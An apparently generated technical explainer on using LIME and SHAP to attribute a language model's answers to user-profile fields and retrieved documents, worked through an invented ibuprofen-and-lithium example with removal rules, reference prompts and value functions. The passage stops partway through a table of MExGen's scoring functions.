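# Using LIME and SHAP to explain how user profiles and retrieved documents influence language model answers

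## What do LIME and SHAP compute?

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Both change pieces of the input, record how the output changes, and summarize the results as one score for each piece. The score is positive if the piece raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The general forms of both methods run the model many times on altered inputs and don't require access to its internals.

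LIME and SHAP both grew out of work on models that return a number. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and give each category a probability. One classifier in the paper distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. The LIME scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players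 who earned it.

A language model that answers questions using a user profile and retrieved documents is harder to explain, because its output is text and its input comes from several sources.

### The system

When a user types a question, the system looks up that user's profile. Each profile field stores a fact or preference, such as an allergy, an occupation or a liking for short answers. A search program called a retriever takes the question, and in some systems the profile too, and returns a few documents from a collection. The system then combines instructions, profile fields, documents and question into one text, the prompt, and passes it to the language model.

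A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. Each token of the answer therefore depends on the prompt and on all the answer tokens before it. Many systems pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The person explaining the answer therefore saves the one that the full prompt produced, called the recorded answer, and keeps it fixed throughout the analysis.

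Features are the units of input that receive scores, here profile fields and documents. A coalition is a subset of the features that stays in the prompt while the others are removed, and the reference prompt is the prompt with every feature removed. Scoring also requires a removal rule, which determines what, if anything, replaces a removed feature, and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to each coalition S. For instance, v(S) can be the log-probability that the model gives to the recorded answer when only the features in S are present. LIME and SHAP then compute the scores from a table of coalitions and their values, without any further use of the language model.

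### An example with three features

Suppose a user asks whether to take ibuprofen, and their profile has a field K, "takes lithium". Lithium treats bipolar disorder, and ibuprofen can raise its level in the blood. The retriever returns documents A and B, which both warn against the combination, and the recorded answer is "avoid it". The three features K, A and B make 2³ = 8 coalitions, so there are eight prompts to run, all of which include the question and the instructions. The values in this example are invented, and a higher value means that the recorded answer is more likely.

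| Features in the prompt | Value v |
|---|---|
| none (reference prompt) | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| A, B | 0 |
| K | 1 |
| K, A | 4 |
| K, B | 4 |
| K, A, B | 4 |

Without K, nothing in the prompt connects the drug in the warnings with this user, so the warnings leave the value at 0. K alone raises it to 1, because the model learned something about lithium and ibuprofen in training (its in-weight knowledge). Adding one warning to K raises the value to 4, and adding the other leaves it there.

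### The leave-one-out effect

The cheapest score is the change in value when one feature goes missing from the full prompt. With N for the set of all features, the leave-one-out effect of feature i is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

For K, the difference is 4 − 0 = 4. For A, it is 4 − 4 = 0 because B still contains the warning, and for B it is also 0 because A still contains it. The calculation takes one run for the full prompt and one per feature, so four runs here.

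A score of zero correctly matches the effect of removing document A alone. But it is an odd score to give someone who wants to know where the answer came from, because removing both documents lowers the value from 4 to 1.

### LIME

LIME uses many altered prompts instead of a few, and summarises them with a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the original model near one input. The surrogate is usually linear, which means it adds an intercept to the coefficients of the features that are present. Ribeiro and colleagues describe each altered text by a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each word that is present and a zero for each that is absent. They use this description so that people can understand the explanation, since the classifier itself may use something much less readable, such as word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words.

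*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard LIME software handles a text of d distinct words.

1. It draws a number s at random between 1 and d, picks s words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. (In the version that Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse, a placeholder token for unknown words takes their place.)
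2. It runs the model on the altered text and notes the output y. It repeats this 5,000 times by default.
3. It gives each altered text a weight for closeness to the original, exp(−D²/2ν²), where D = 1 − √(1 − s/d) is the cosine distance between the text's row of ones and zeros and a row of all ones, and ν is a bandwidth with the default value 0.25.
4. It fits the linear surrogate by weighted ridge regression, that is, by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors plus a small penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the scores.

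The weight in step 3 depends only on how many words are missing, not which ones. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the penalty in step 4 has little effect with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words. The method in the 2016 paper did more to keep the explanation short. It first chose a fixed number of features with the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitted coefficients for those features alone.

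To apply LIME to profile fields and documents, we let each entry in the row of ones and zeros stand for one field or document instead of one word. The output y is v(S).

Three features give only eight coalitions, so there is no need to sample. Fitting the linear surrogate to all eight with equal weights and no penalty gives coefficients of 3.25 for K, 0.75 for A and 0.75 for B, with an intercept of −0.75. In a complete, equally weighted table, a feature's coefficient is the average value with it minus the average value without it. For K that is 13/4 − 0 = 3.25, and for A it is 8/4 − 5/4 = 0.75. The intercept is the overall average, 13/8, minus half the sum of the coefficients, 4.75/2.

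This surrogate accounts for about 84% of the variance in v, but it is wrong on five of the eight coalitions. It gives 2.5 for K alone, where the true value is 1. It gives 0.75 for the two documents without K and −0.75 for the reference prompt, where the true values are both 0. A linear formula cannot express that a warning matters only when K is present, so it spreads that effect across the coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the fit on the sampled inputs and showing that estimate to the user, which is useful but limited advice.

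The closeness weights also affect the scores. At the default bandwidth, the full prompt has weight 1, a prompt with one of three features missing has 0.76, a prompt with two missing has 0.24, and the reference prompt has about 0.0003. Refitting the eight coalitions with these weights, still without a penalty, gives about 3.97 for K and 0.69 for each document. (With eight rows of data instead of 5,000, the penalty would not be negligible.) As the bandwidth shrinks toward zero, the fit comes to depend only on the full prompt and the three prompts with one feature missing. A linear surrogate with an intercept has four free numbers, so it can fit those four points exactly, and its coefficients become 4, 0 and 0. These are the leave-one-out effects, so leave-one-out is the small-bandwidth limit of LIME on a complete table like this one.

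Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose LIME's bandwidth and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their experiments, the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, although the text and the model were unchanged.

### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to split a payoff that players in a game earn together. In a prompt, the features are the players and v is the payoff. If we add the features to the reference prompt one at a time, each feature gets credit for the change in v when it is added. That change can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

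Three features can be added in six orders. K comes first in two of them and adds 1 each time. In the other four, at least one warning is already present, and K adds 4. Its Shapley value is therefore (1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/6 = 3. Document A adds something only in the order K, A, B, where it raises the value from 1 to 4. In the other five orders, A adds nothing because either K is still missing or K and B have already brought the value to 4. So A gets 3/6 = 0.5, and B gets 0.5 by the same reasoning.

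The formula groups the orders by the coalition S that is already in place when feature i arrives. With n features in all and |S| for the size of S,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what i adds to S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

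Why this average and not some other? The standard defence is that four requirements leave no alternative. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state them for a game in which the empty coalition is worth 0:

- Efficiency: the scores of all features add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
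- Additivity: if v is a sum of two games, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two. (Their version also covers multiples of a game.)

The example shows how the proof works. We can write v as a sum of simple games, each of which has a nonzero value only when every feature in a particular group is present. The game for {K} has value 1, and the games for {K, A} and {K, B} each have value 3. With all three features present, these add up to 7, but the true value is 4, so the game for {K, A, B} has value −3, which corrects for the second warning adding nothing. In each simple game, the dummy requirement gives zero to features outside the group, while symmetry and efficiency force an equal split among those inside. Additivity lets us sum these shares, so K gets 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 3 and A gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The requirements allow no other values, and the same argument works for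 any v because every game can be broken up in this way.

Efficiency is the main property that distinguishes the methods. Leave-one-out effects and equal-weight linear coefficients both satisfy symmetry, dummy and additivity, but neither is guaranteed to sum to the full prompt's value. The linear coefficients sum to 4.75, while the full prompt is worth 4. The leave-one-out effects sum to 4 only by coincidence. If K stays in the prompt permanently and A and B are the only features, their leave-one-out effects are still 0 and 0, although the pair raises the value by 3. If the scores don't need to sum to a particular total, the main argument for preferring Shapley's average no longer applies.

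### SHAP and Kernel SHAP

SHAP is the Shapley value with a model's output as the payoff. Lundberg and Lee started from explanations of the same form as LIME's, an intercept plus a score for each feature present, and listed three properties that such an explanation should have. Local accuracy means that the explanation reproduces the model's output on the input in question. Missingness means that a feature absent from that input gets a score of 0. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, the feature's score doesn't fall. They proved that only the Shapley values have all three properties. The theorem takes the payoff function v as given. They define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known values of the features in S, which suits a table of patient data. For a prompt, the removal rule has to define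 v(S).

They also tested the scores against people's intuitions. In one story, three men took a quiz and earned money according to the best score among them. They got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so the profit was $5. The Shapley split is $3, $2 and $0. Leave-one-out would credit the best player with $1 and the others with nothing, because without him the group would still have earned $4. The researchers gave this story to 52 people and a second one, about symptoms and a sickness score, to 30. People's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. This is decent evidence about how people like to divide a prize, but its relevance to explaining a language model depends on whether the reader of the explanation wants credit divided among the inputs.

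Computing the Shapley value exactly takes all 2ⁿ coalitions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features, which would already mean about a million prompts. Kernel SHAP, also from the 2017 paper, gets the same numbers from a regression, and a regression can make do with a sample of coalitions. It fits LIME's linear surrogate, drops the penalty, and gives a coalition of s features out of n the weight

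$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

where the binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of that size. For the reference prompt and the full prompt (s = 0 and s = n) the denominator is zero and the weight infinite. In practice these two become strict conditions: the intercept must equal v of the reference prompt, and intercept plus scores must equal v of the full prompt.

In the ibuprofen example, the formula gives 1/3 for both s = 1 and s = 2, so the six coalitions between the empty and full ones have equal weight. The conditions set the intercept to 0 and the sum of the scores to 4. If each document's score is a, K's score is 4 − 2a. Ignoring sign, the surrogate's errors are then 2a − 3 on {K}, 2a on {A, B}, and a on each of the other four coalitions. The sum of their squares is (2a − 3)² + 8a², which is smallest at a = 0.5. The resulting scores, 3 for K and 0.5 for each document,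 match the Shapley values.

In this example, Kernel SHAP and the equal-weight LIME fit both give the six middle coalitions equal weight. The only difference is that Kernel SHAP must fit the reference prompt and the full prompt exactly, which changes the coefficients from 3.25, 0.75 and 0.75 to 3, 0.5 and 0.5.

With more features, the weights between the empty and full coalitions are no longer equal. At n = 10, a coalition of one feature has weight 0.1, about 70 times the weight of a coalition of five (about 0.0014). The weights are also symmetric, so a nearly empty prompt gets the same weight as a nearly full one, whereas LIME's closeness weights fall steadily as features go missing. Lundberg and Lee called LIME's weights heuristic and noted that a regression using them does not return Shapley values. The idea of getting such values from a regression predates both methods. *Least Square Approximations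 and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) traces the Shapley weights to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988, and credits Hammer and Holzman with showing that equal weights and no side conditions produce the Banzhaf value, another way of scoring players in a game. The coefficients 3.25, 0.75 and 0.75 are Banzhaf values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) also treats the Shapley value as one of several known results that the same regression gives under different weights.

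### Why the three sets of scores differ

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results. In the ibuprofen example, the three methods differ only in how they summarise the results. They all use the same table of eight values, so their different answers don't come from sampling noise or arithmetic errors.

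For each feature, all three are averages of the same four numbers, but with different weights. Each number is the amount the feature adds to one coalition of the other two features.

| Already in the prompt | K adds | Weight in leave-one-out | Weight in Shapley value | Weight in equal-weight linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
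| A, B | 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| **Score of K** | | **4** | **3** | **3.25** |

Document A adds 3 when K is the only other item in the prompt and 0 in every other case. That one case has a weight of 0 in leave-one-out, 1/6 in the Shapley value and 1/4 in the equal-weight fit, so A's scores are 0, 0.5 and 0.75, respectively.

The choice among them depends on which altered prompts someone cares about. An engineer who wants to shorten the prompt by dropping document B can use the leave-one-out effect, which is 0, so the answer won't suffer. The Shapley value of 0.5 would be misleading for this decision. A reviewer who wants to divide responsibility for "avoid it" among the sources can use the Shapley values, since they add up to the 4 units being divided. The linear coefficients suit someone who expects many different combinations of fields and documents and wants one rough formula for all of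 them.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves this formally. It starts from the point that LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion (which hides one piece of the input at a time, as leave-one-out does) and five other methods all approximate the model around the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. No method can therefore be the best approximation in every neighbourhood. In practice the disagreements are large. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

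All three summaries underestimate the effect of removing both documents from the full prompt. The actual loss is 3 units, but adding the two documents' scores predicts a loss of 0 with leave-one-out effects, 1 with Shapley values and 1.5 with linear coefficients. The predictions are too low because a list with one number per feature cannot show that either warning is enough but that the answer depends heavily on having at least one.

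## What counts as a feature, and what does it mean to remove one?

In the ibuprofen example, leave-one-out scores documents A and B at zero because they duplicate each other. Treating them as a single feature fixes this, since the pair's leave-one-out effect is 3. But it also changes the Shapley value of the profile field K, even though the model, prompt and answer stay the same. The scores depend on how the prompt is divided into features and on what the removal rule puts in place of removed features.

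### Choosing the features

The smallest possible feature is a token. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to prompts, also allows sentences or concepts. Single tokens are a poor choice for a profile. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) studies a language model that classifies table rows written out as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". Deleting only the "5" leaves an age of 0, so the model responds to a false age instead of a missing one. *TabSHAP* therefore removes the label and the value together. The argument for this choice is good, but the paper doesn't test it against token deletion.

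People can also act on scores for whole profile fields and whole documents. A user can delete a field, and an operator can drop a document from the collection. Sentences are more useful as features when a document is long and only one line contains the warning, although a sentence that begins with "It" may make little sense without the one before. Scoring the whole profile as one feature shows whether personalization mattered but not which fact was responsible.

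Smaller features also require more computation. Five documents and ten profile fields make 15 features and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 coalitions. If each document has 30 sentences, scoring each sentence separately makes 160 features, which is too many to compute exact Shapley values. MExGen, an adaptation of LIME and SHAP to written answers, scores large units first and splits only the important ones.

Sometimes one fact appears in several places. A profile might contain "takes lithium" and a note about a lithium blood test, so deleting the first field still leaves the model with a strong hint. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using concepts as its units. For example, it treats the ages of two job candidates as one concept and changes them together, even though they appear in different sentences.

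### How pooling moves credit

If we pool documents A and B into one feature, the ibuprofen example has two features, which can be added in two orders. K adds 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. The pooled documents add 0 if they come first and 3 if they come second, so their value is 1.5. When the documents were separate features, K's value was 3 and the documents' values added up to 1.

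K loses credit because it comes first more often. It adds only 1 when it comes first, which happens in half of the orders with two features but a third of them with three. Splitting the documents more finely increases K's credit. Suppose each document states the warning in two sentences, and any one of the four sentences is enough. K then comes first in only a fifth of the orders and gets 3.4, which leaves 0.6 to be split among the four sentences. In general, with m interchangeable warnings, K gets 4 − 3/(m + 1).

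So someone who wants to make the documents look unimportant can cut them into smaller pieces. But pooling features does not always move credit. If the profile also lists a favourite colour that affects nothing, combining it with K leaves the other scores unchanged. Credit moves in the ibuprofen example because A and B duplicate each other and both depend on K. The safest approach is to choose the features before seeing any scores, using units that someone could actually add or remove.

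### Removal rules

There are four common removal rules, here applied to the field "takes lithium".

| Removal rule | What replaces the field | What the score of K measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | the effect of telling the model about the lithium |
| Placeholder | "[removed]" or "_" | the same, plus any effect of the placeholder |
| Swapped value | "takes no medication" | the difference between this user and one who takes nothing |
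| Rewriting by a language model | new text without the fact | the effect of the fact, plus any other changes in the rewrite |

Deletion and swapping can give very different scores. After deletion, the profile no longer states whether the user takes medication, but the model can still give a general warning or infer a drug from other fields. If another field says "diagnosed with bipolar disorder", lithium is a reasonable inference, and the model may answer much as it did before. K would then get a low score even though the model relied on it when it was present. Swapping in "takes no medication" rules out that inference but gives the model false information about the user. Deletion is therefore better for measuring what the system gained by storing the fact, and swapping is better for testing how it would treat a different person.

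Matton and colleagues use both kinds of change. They ask a second language model to edit a question so that a concept's value is either different or impossible to determine. Swapping values is particularly good at exposing bias. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 chose a woman over a man for a nursing job in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time, and its written explanations never mentioned gender.

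Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, give numbers for deletion, placeholders and swaps in one experiment. Each prompt has eleven slots followed by "3+2=". The first slot holds one of seven texts or nothing, and each of the other ten holds a worked example or nothing. Half of the examples are wrong. The value is the probability that the next token is "5", divided by its probability when the prompt contains only the sum. They ran all 8,192 prompts and fitted a linear surrogate with one coefficient for each text.

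For the model GPT-OSS-20B, the coefficients imply an average value of about 3.2 when the first slot is empty. Adding "Pretend you're a math expert" (coefficient −3.057) lowers the average to about 0.2, and "Ignore what I say next" (−2.929) lowers it nearly as much. But replacing one instruction with the other changes the average by only 0.128, so someone who tried only that swap would conclude that the instruction hardly matters.

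One of the seven texts was an underscore, which the researchers included to check for "token noise", an effect Mohammadi had described in which uninformative tokens change a model's output. The underscore lowered the average by 0.231 for GPT-OSS-20B, or about 7%. For Mistral-7B the change was 0.020, too small to distinguish from zero. A placeholder that is neutral for one model may not be neutral for another, so it's worth testing the placeholder on the model being used. The experiment used one toy sum and two fairly small models, and the effects may differ in size in a system that answers medical questions.

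### The reference prompt

Shapley values divide up the difference in value between the full prompt and the reference prompt, so changing the reference prompt changes the total to be divided. Under the swap rule, the reference prompt contains "takes no medication" and no documents. Suppose this makes "avoid it" less likely than deletion does, and lowers the value of every prompt without K from 0 to −2. Measured from the new reference prompt, K alone is worth 3, and K with one or both documents is worth 6. K's Shapley value rises from 3 to (3 + 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6)/6 = 5, while each document's stays at 0.5.

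A different swap could move K's score the other way. Warfarin, a blood thinner, is also dangerous with ibuprofen. If "takes warfarin" replaces "takes lithium", the model will probably still answer "avoid it", and K may score close to 0. The score would be correct as a comparison between two patients who should both avoid ibuprofen, but it would be a very poor explanation of why this patient should avoid it.

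Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that people should choose the reference deliberately, as part of the question. To explain why a student's work got a B+, they would compare it with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions. They tried this with a high-income applicant whom a loan-scoring model had rejected. Compared with all applicants, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, which is the comparison a rejected applicant would want, they scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These are small numbers, but the applicant's whole score was only 0.28.

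For text, Merrick and Taly mention the empty string as a possible reference. It works reasonably well if we want to know what the profile and documents added to a bare question. We can also average the scores over many references, such as the profiles of other users, but positive and negative scores can then cancel. In their model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 in a prediction of 210 rentals, but it had the largest score, ignoring sign, in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the scores before trusting an average.

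A surrogate model can also mispredict the value of the reference prompt. In the experiment by Lauziere and colleagues, the bare sum has a value of 1 because its probability is divided by itself. The surrogate's intercept should estimate this value, but it is 3.324 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.604 for Mistral-7B. Lauziere and colleagues nevertheless call the intercept the baseline and express coefficients as percentages of it. The surrogates explain 76% and 72% of the variance, so a good overall fit doesn't guarantee a good fit at the reference. Kernel SHAP would have forced the intercept to equal 1.

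### Unfamiliar inputs

A prompt full of gaps may be unlike anything the model saw in training. If the model's output changes, the broken text may be as much the cause as the missing information.

Statisticians know this problem from tables of data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, criticise methods that shuffle one column and measure how the predictions change. Shuffling pregnancy status while leaving gender alone forces a model to make predictions about pregnant men. In a simulation with known coefficients, they made two of ten features strongly correlated. Shuffling ranked those two above three others with the same coefficients when the model was a random forest or a neural network, but not when it was linear. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, make the same criticism and propose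 restricted alternatives.

Hooker and Mentch exempt LIME from their criticism because it examines a model's behaviour close to the original data. For text, that reason depends on LIME's closeness weights, which limit the influence of texts with most of their words missing. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, so they don't limit the influence of these texts.

If replacing some words lowers a model's confidence, the replacement caused the drop, however strange the new text is. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. But they object that the model never learned how to treat such text, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as the random numbers used to initialize it. People who read a feature score expect it to reflect what the model learned, and a score from broken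 text only partly does.

They compared five removal rules on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they had trained as classifiers. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and used the loss of accuracy to judge how unfamiliar the result was. The best rules were a special mask token and a setting that makes the model ignore the removed positions. Deletion was up to 4.72 percentage points worse than the best rule for RoBERTa on film reviews. Averaging over plausible words supplied by another model was regularly more than 10 points worse, which is a warning against assuming that natural-looking text solves the problem. (The new words may also have pointed to a different category, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole loss.)

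Training on texts with gaps helped far more than any choice of rule. It improved accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary ones by an average of 0.7 points. Someone explaining a commercial language model usually can't retrain it, but they can choose features whose removal leaves a normal prompt. Many real users have short profiles, and a retriever can return three documents instead of four, so deleting a whole field or document is much less disruptive than deleting every fifth word. The reference prompt may still be odd if the instructions say to use the documents below and there aren't any.

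### Fluent alternatives

Another way to avoid broken text is to have a language model fill the gaps. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this for text classifiers. The method chooses which words to keep, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a fluent text that keeps those words unchanged and fills the other positions. It writes 20 such texts for each explanation, half meant to preserve the classifier's original category and half meant to change it. The method then fits a weighted linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does.

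The researchers tested the method on BERT classifiers, using 150 short texts that the classifiers had categorized correctly, 50 from each of three datasets. Human annotators had marked the words that justified each category. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one. Random scores would give 0.5. LLiMe also uses a language model, but lets it paraphrase freely. Partition SHAP is a version of SHAP that scores nested groups of words.

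| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | **0.681** | **0.627** | **0.598** |

LIME-LLM ranks first on all three datasets, but not on every measure. On film reviews, Partition SHAP has a higher precision-recall score, 0.455 against LIME-LLM's 0.425.

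LIME-LLM's lead over LIME is also hard to interpret. Mihaila and colleagues say that broken sentences provide no signal about grammar, but a lack of signal would put the score near 0.5. LIME scored 0.255, so it ranked the words roughly backwards, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. Fluency alone doesn't explain such a systematic error.

More importantly, the test measures agreement with people, and a classifier may rely on words that no person would mark. LIME-LLM deliberately replaces words that seem likely to matter, so the filling model's choices may improve the agreement without revealing anything about BERT. The results are encouraging for short classification tasks, but they don't establish that the method works for written answers or for prompts with long documents.

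A drawback of fluent rewriting is that it may change more than intended. Mihaila and colleagues make this criticism of LLiMe, whose paraphrases can alter vocabulary, syntax and tone at once. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in *RATE*, their paper on reward models, which score language models' answers during training. They asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, and it nearly always corrected typos too. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the effect of those corrections to the change in sentiment.

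Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite twice. For document A, the first rewrite would take out the lithium warning and the second would put it back. We would then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the effect of the correction cancels. Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right average effect under two assumptions: the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effects add to the effect of the intended change.

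A user profile can easily violate both. A rewriter that removes "takes lithium" may also remove "diagnosed with bipolar disorder" to keep the profile consistent. If the second rewrite restores both facts, the measured effect of lithium includes the effect of the diagnosis. If it restores only the lithium, the comparison measures the effect of lithium for a user with no recorded diagnosis, which may differ from its effect for this user.

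## How is a written answer turned into a number?

LIME and SHAP work by subtracting values, so the value function has to turn written answers such as "avoid it" and "it's fine with food" into numbers. The ibuprofen example used the log-probability of the recorded answer, with invented figures. Log-probability is a common choice, but it sometimes measures the wrong thing, and some companies don't let outsiders compute it.

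### The log-probability of the recorded answer

For this value function, the model doesn't have to write anything new. We give it the altered prompt followed by the recorded answer, and a single run yields the probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. If the recorded answer consists of the tokens y₁ to y_ℓ, and x_S is the prompt with coalition S, then

$$v(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid x_S, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

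Suppose the answer "avoid it" is two tokens. With the full prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "avoid" and then 0.9 to "it", so the answer has probability 0.72 and log-probability −0.33. With the reference prompt, the two probabilities are 0.0165 and 0.8, so the answer has probability 0.0132 and log-probability −4.33. The difference is 4, which means that the profile and documents made the answer about 55 times as likely. The ibuprofen table has the same difference, but with the reference prompt's value set to 0. Subtracting the same number from every value leaves the scores unchanged.

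*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the sum by ℓ, so that long answers don't get larger values just for being long. For a single recorded answer, this shrinks all the scores by the same factor. The paper also notes that log-probabilities tend to respond more linearly to the input than probabilities do, which helps when fitting a linear surrogate.

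A log-probability can't rise above 0, so it differs little between answers that are already likely. The logit-scaled form, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the whole answer, has no upper limit. ContextCite, a method related to LIME for retrieved text, uses this form. If another document raised the probability of "avoid it" from 0.72 to 0.99, the log-probability would rise by 0.32 and the logit-scaled value by 3.65. For long answers the choice rarely matters, because p is usually so small that 1 − p is practically 1 and the two forms give almost the same number.

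### Same advice, different words

Suppose the profile also includes "likes short answers". Removing that field lowers the probability that the answer opens with "avoid" from 0.8 to 0.1, and the model would probably write "You should not take ibuprofen with lithium" instead. The log-probability of the recorded answer drops by log 8, or about 2.1. This leave-one-out effect is more than half as large as K's, although the user would get the same advice without the field.

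This score is correct as an account of the wording, since the field did make the words "avoid it" more likely. It's misleading for someone who wants to know why the system advised against ibuprofen. That person could compare two answers instead:

$$v(S) = \log p(\text{“avoid it”} \mid x_S) - \log p(\text{“take it”} \mid x_S).$$

The log-odds between two answers is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a user's liking for short answers makes both "take it" and "avoid it" eight times as likely, the ratio doesn't change and that profile field scores 0. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses log-odds for questions that a model must answer with "true" or "false". It adds up the probabilities of nine spellings of each label, such as "True" and "TRUE", so that a change in capitalization doesn't count as a different answer. But log-odds require us to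 know the alternative answer in advance. If the realistic alternative to "avoid it" is "ask your doctor", comparing "avoid it" with "take it" will miss that alternative.

We can also let the model write a new answer for each coalition and measure how similar it is to the recorded one. TokenSHAP, a 2024 method by Goldshmidt and Horovicz that estimates Shapley values for the tokens of a prompt from randomly chosen coalitions, does this, and so does *llmSHAP*. A small model turns each answer into an embedding E, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the value is the cosine similarity

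$$v(S) = \frac{E(R_N) \cdot E(R_S)}{\lVert E(R_N) \rVert \, \lVert E(R_S) \rVert},$$

where R_N is the answer to the full prompt and R_S the answer to the prompt with coalition S. This needs only text, and it should treat "avoid it" and "you should not take it" as close. Whether it puts "you should take it" far enough away depends on the embedding model, so it's worth checking a few such pairs before trusting the scores.

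Similarity can also hide the fact that a feature pushed the model away from the recorded answer. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the full prompt has the highest possible value, 1, because its answer is identical to the recorded one. Removing a feature can then only lower the value or leave it unchanged, so no leave-one-out effect is negative. Even a document that recommended ibuprofen would score zero or higher. Under log-probability, removing that document would make "avoid it" more likely, so its score would be negative.

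### Scores for one claim

A long answer makes several claims, and a user may doubt only one. Since the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, we can score one sentence by adding up only the terms for its tokens. Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values are additive, so the scores for the separate sentences sum to the score for the whole answer. The same works for single tokens. In the two-token example, "avoid" accounts for 3.88 of the 4 units and "it" for 0.12.

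But when we score a later sentence of the recorded answer, the earlier sentences stay in the input. Suppose the answer is "Ibuprofen can raise your lithium level. Avoid it." If we remove K from the prompt, the input still contains "your lithium level" from the first sentence, so "Avoid it" remains likely. K therefore gets a high score for the first sentence and a low score for "Avoid it". Someone who scored only "Avoid it" would conclude that the profile hardly mattered.

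### MExGen

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built MExGen to explain summaries and answers that a model bases on long texts. They compared six value functions for text, which they call scalarizers.

| Scalarizer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | average log-probability of the recorded answer's tokens |
| Sim | cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new and recorded answers |
| BERT | how well the tokens of the two answers match, judged by embeddings that take context into account |
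| BART | how likely a second model finds the recorded answer after reading the new one |
| SUMM | much the same as BART, modelled on code in the SHAP software |
| Log NLI | log-odds that the two answers imply each other, according to a model trained to judge implication |

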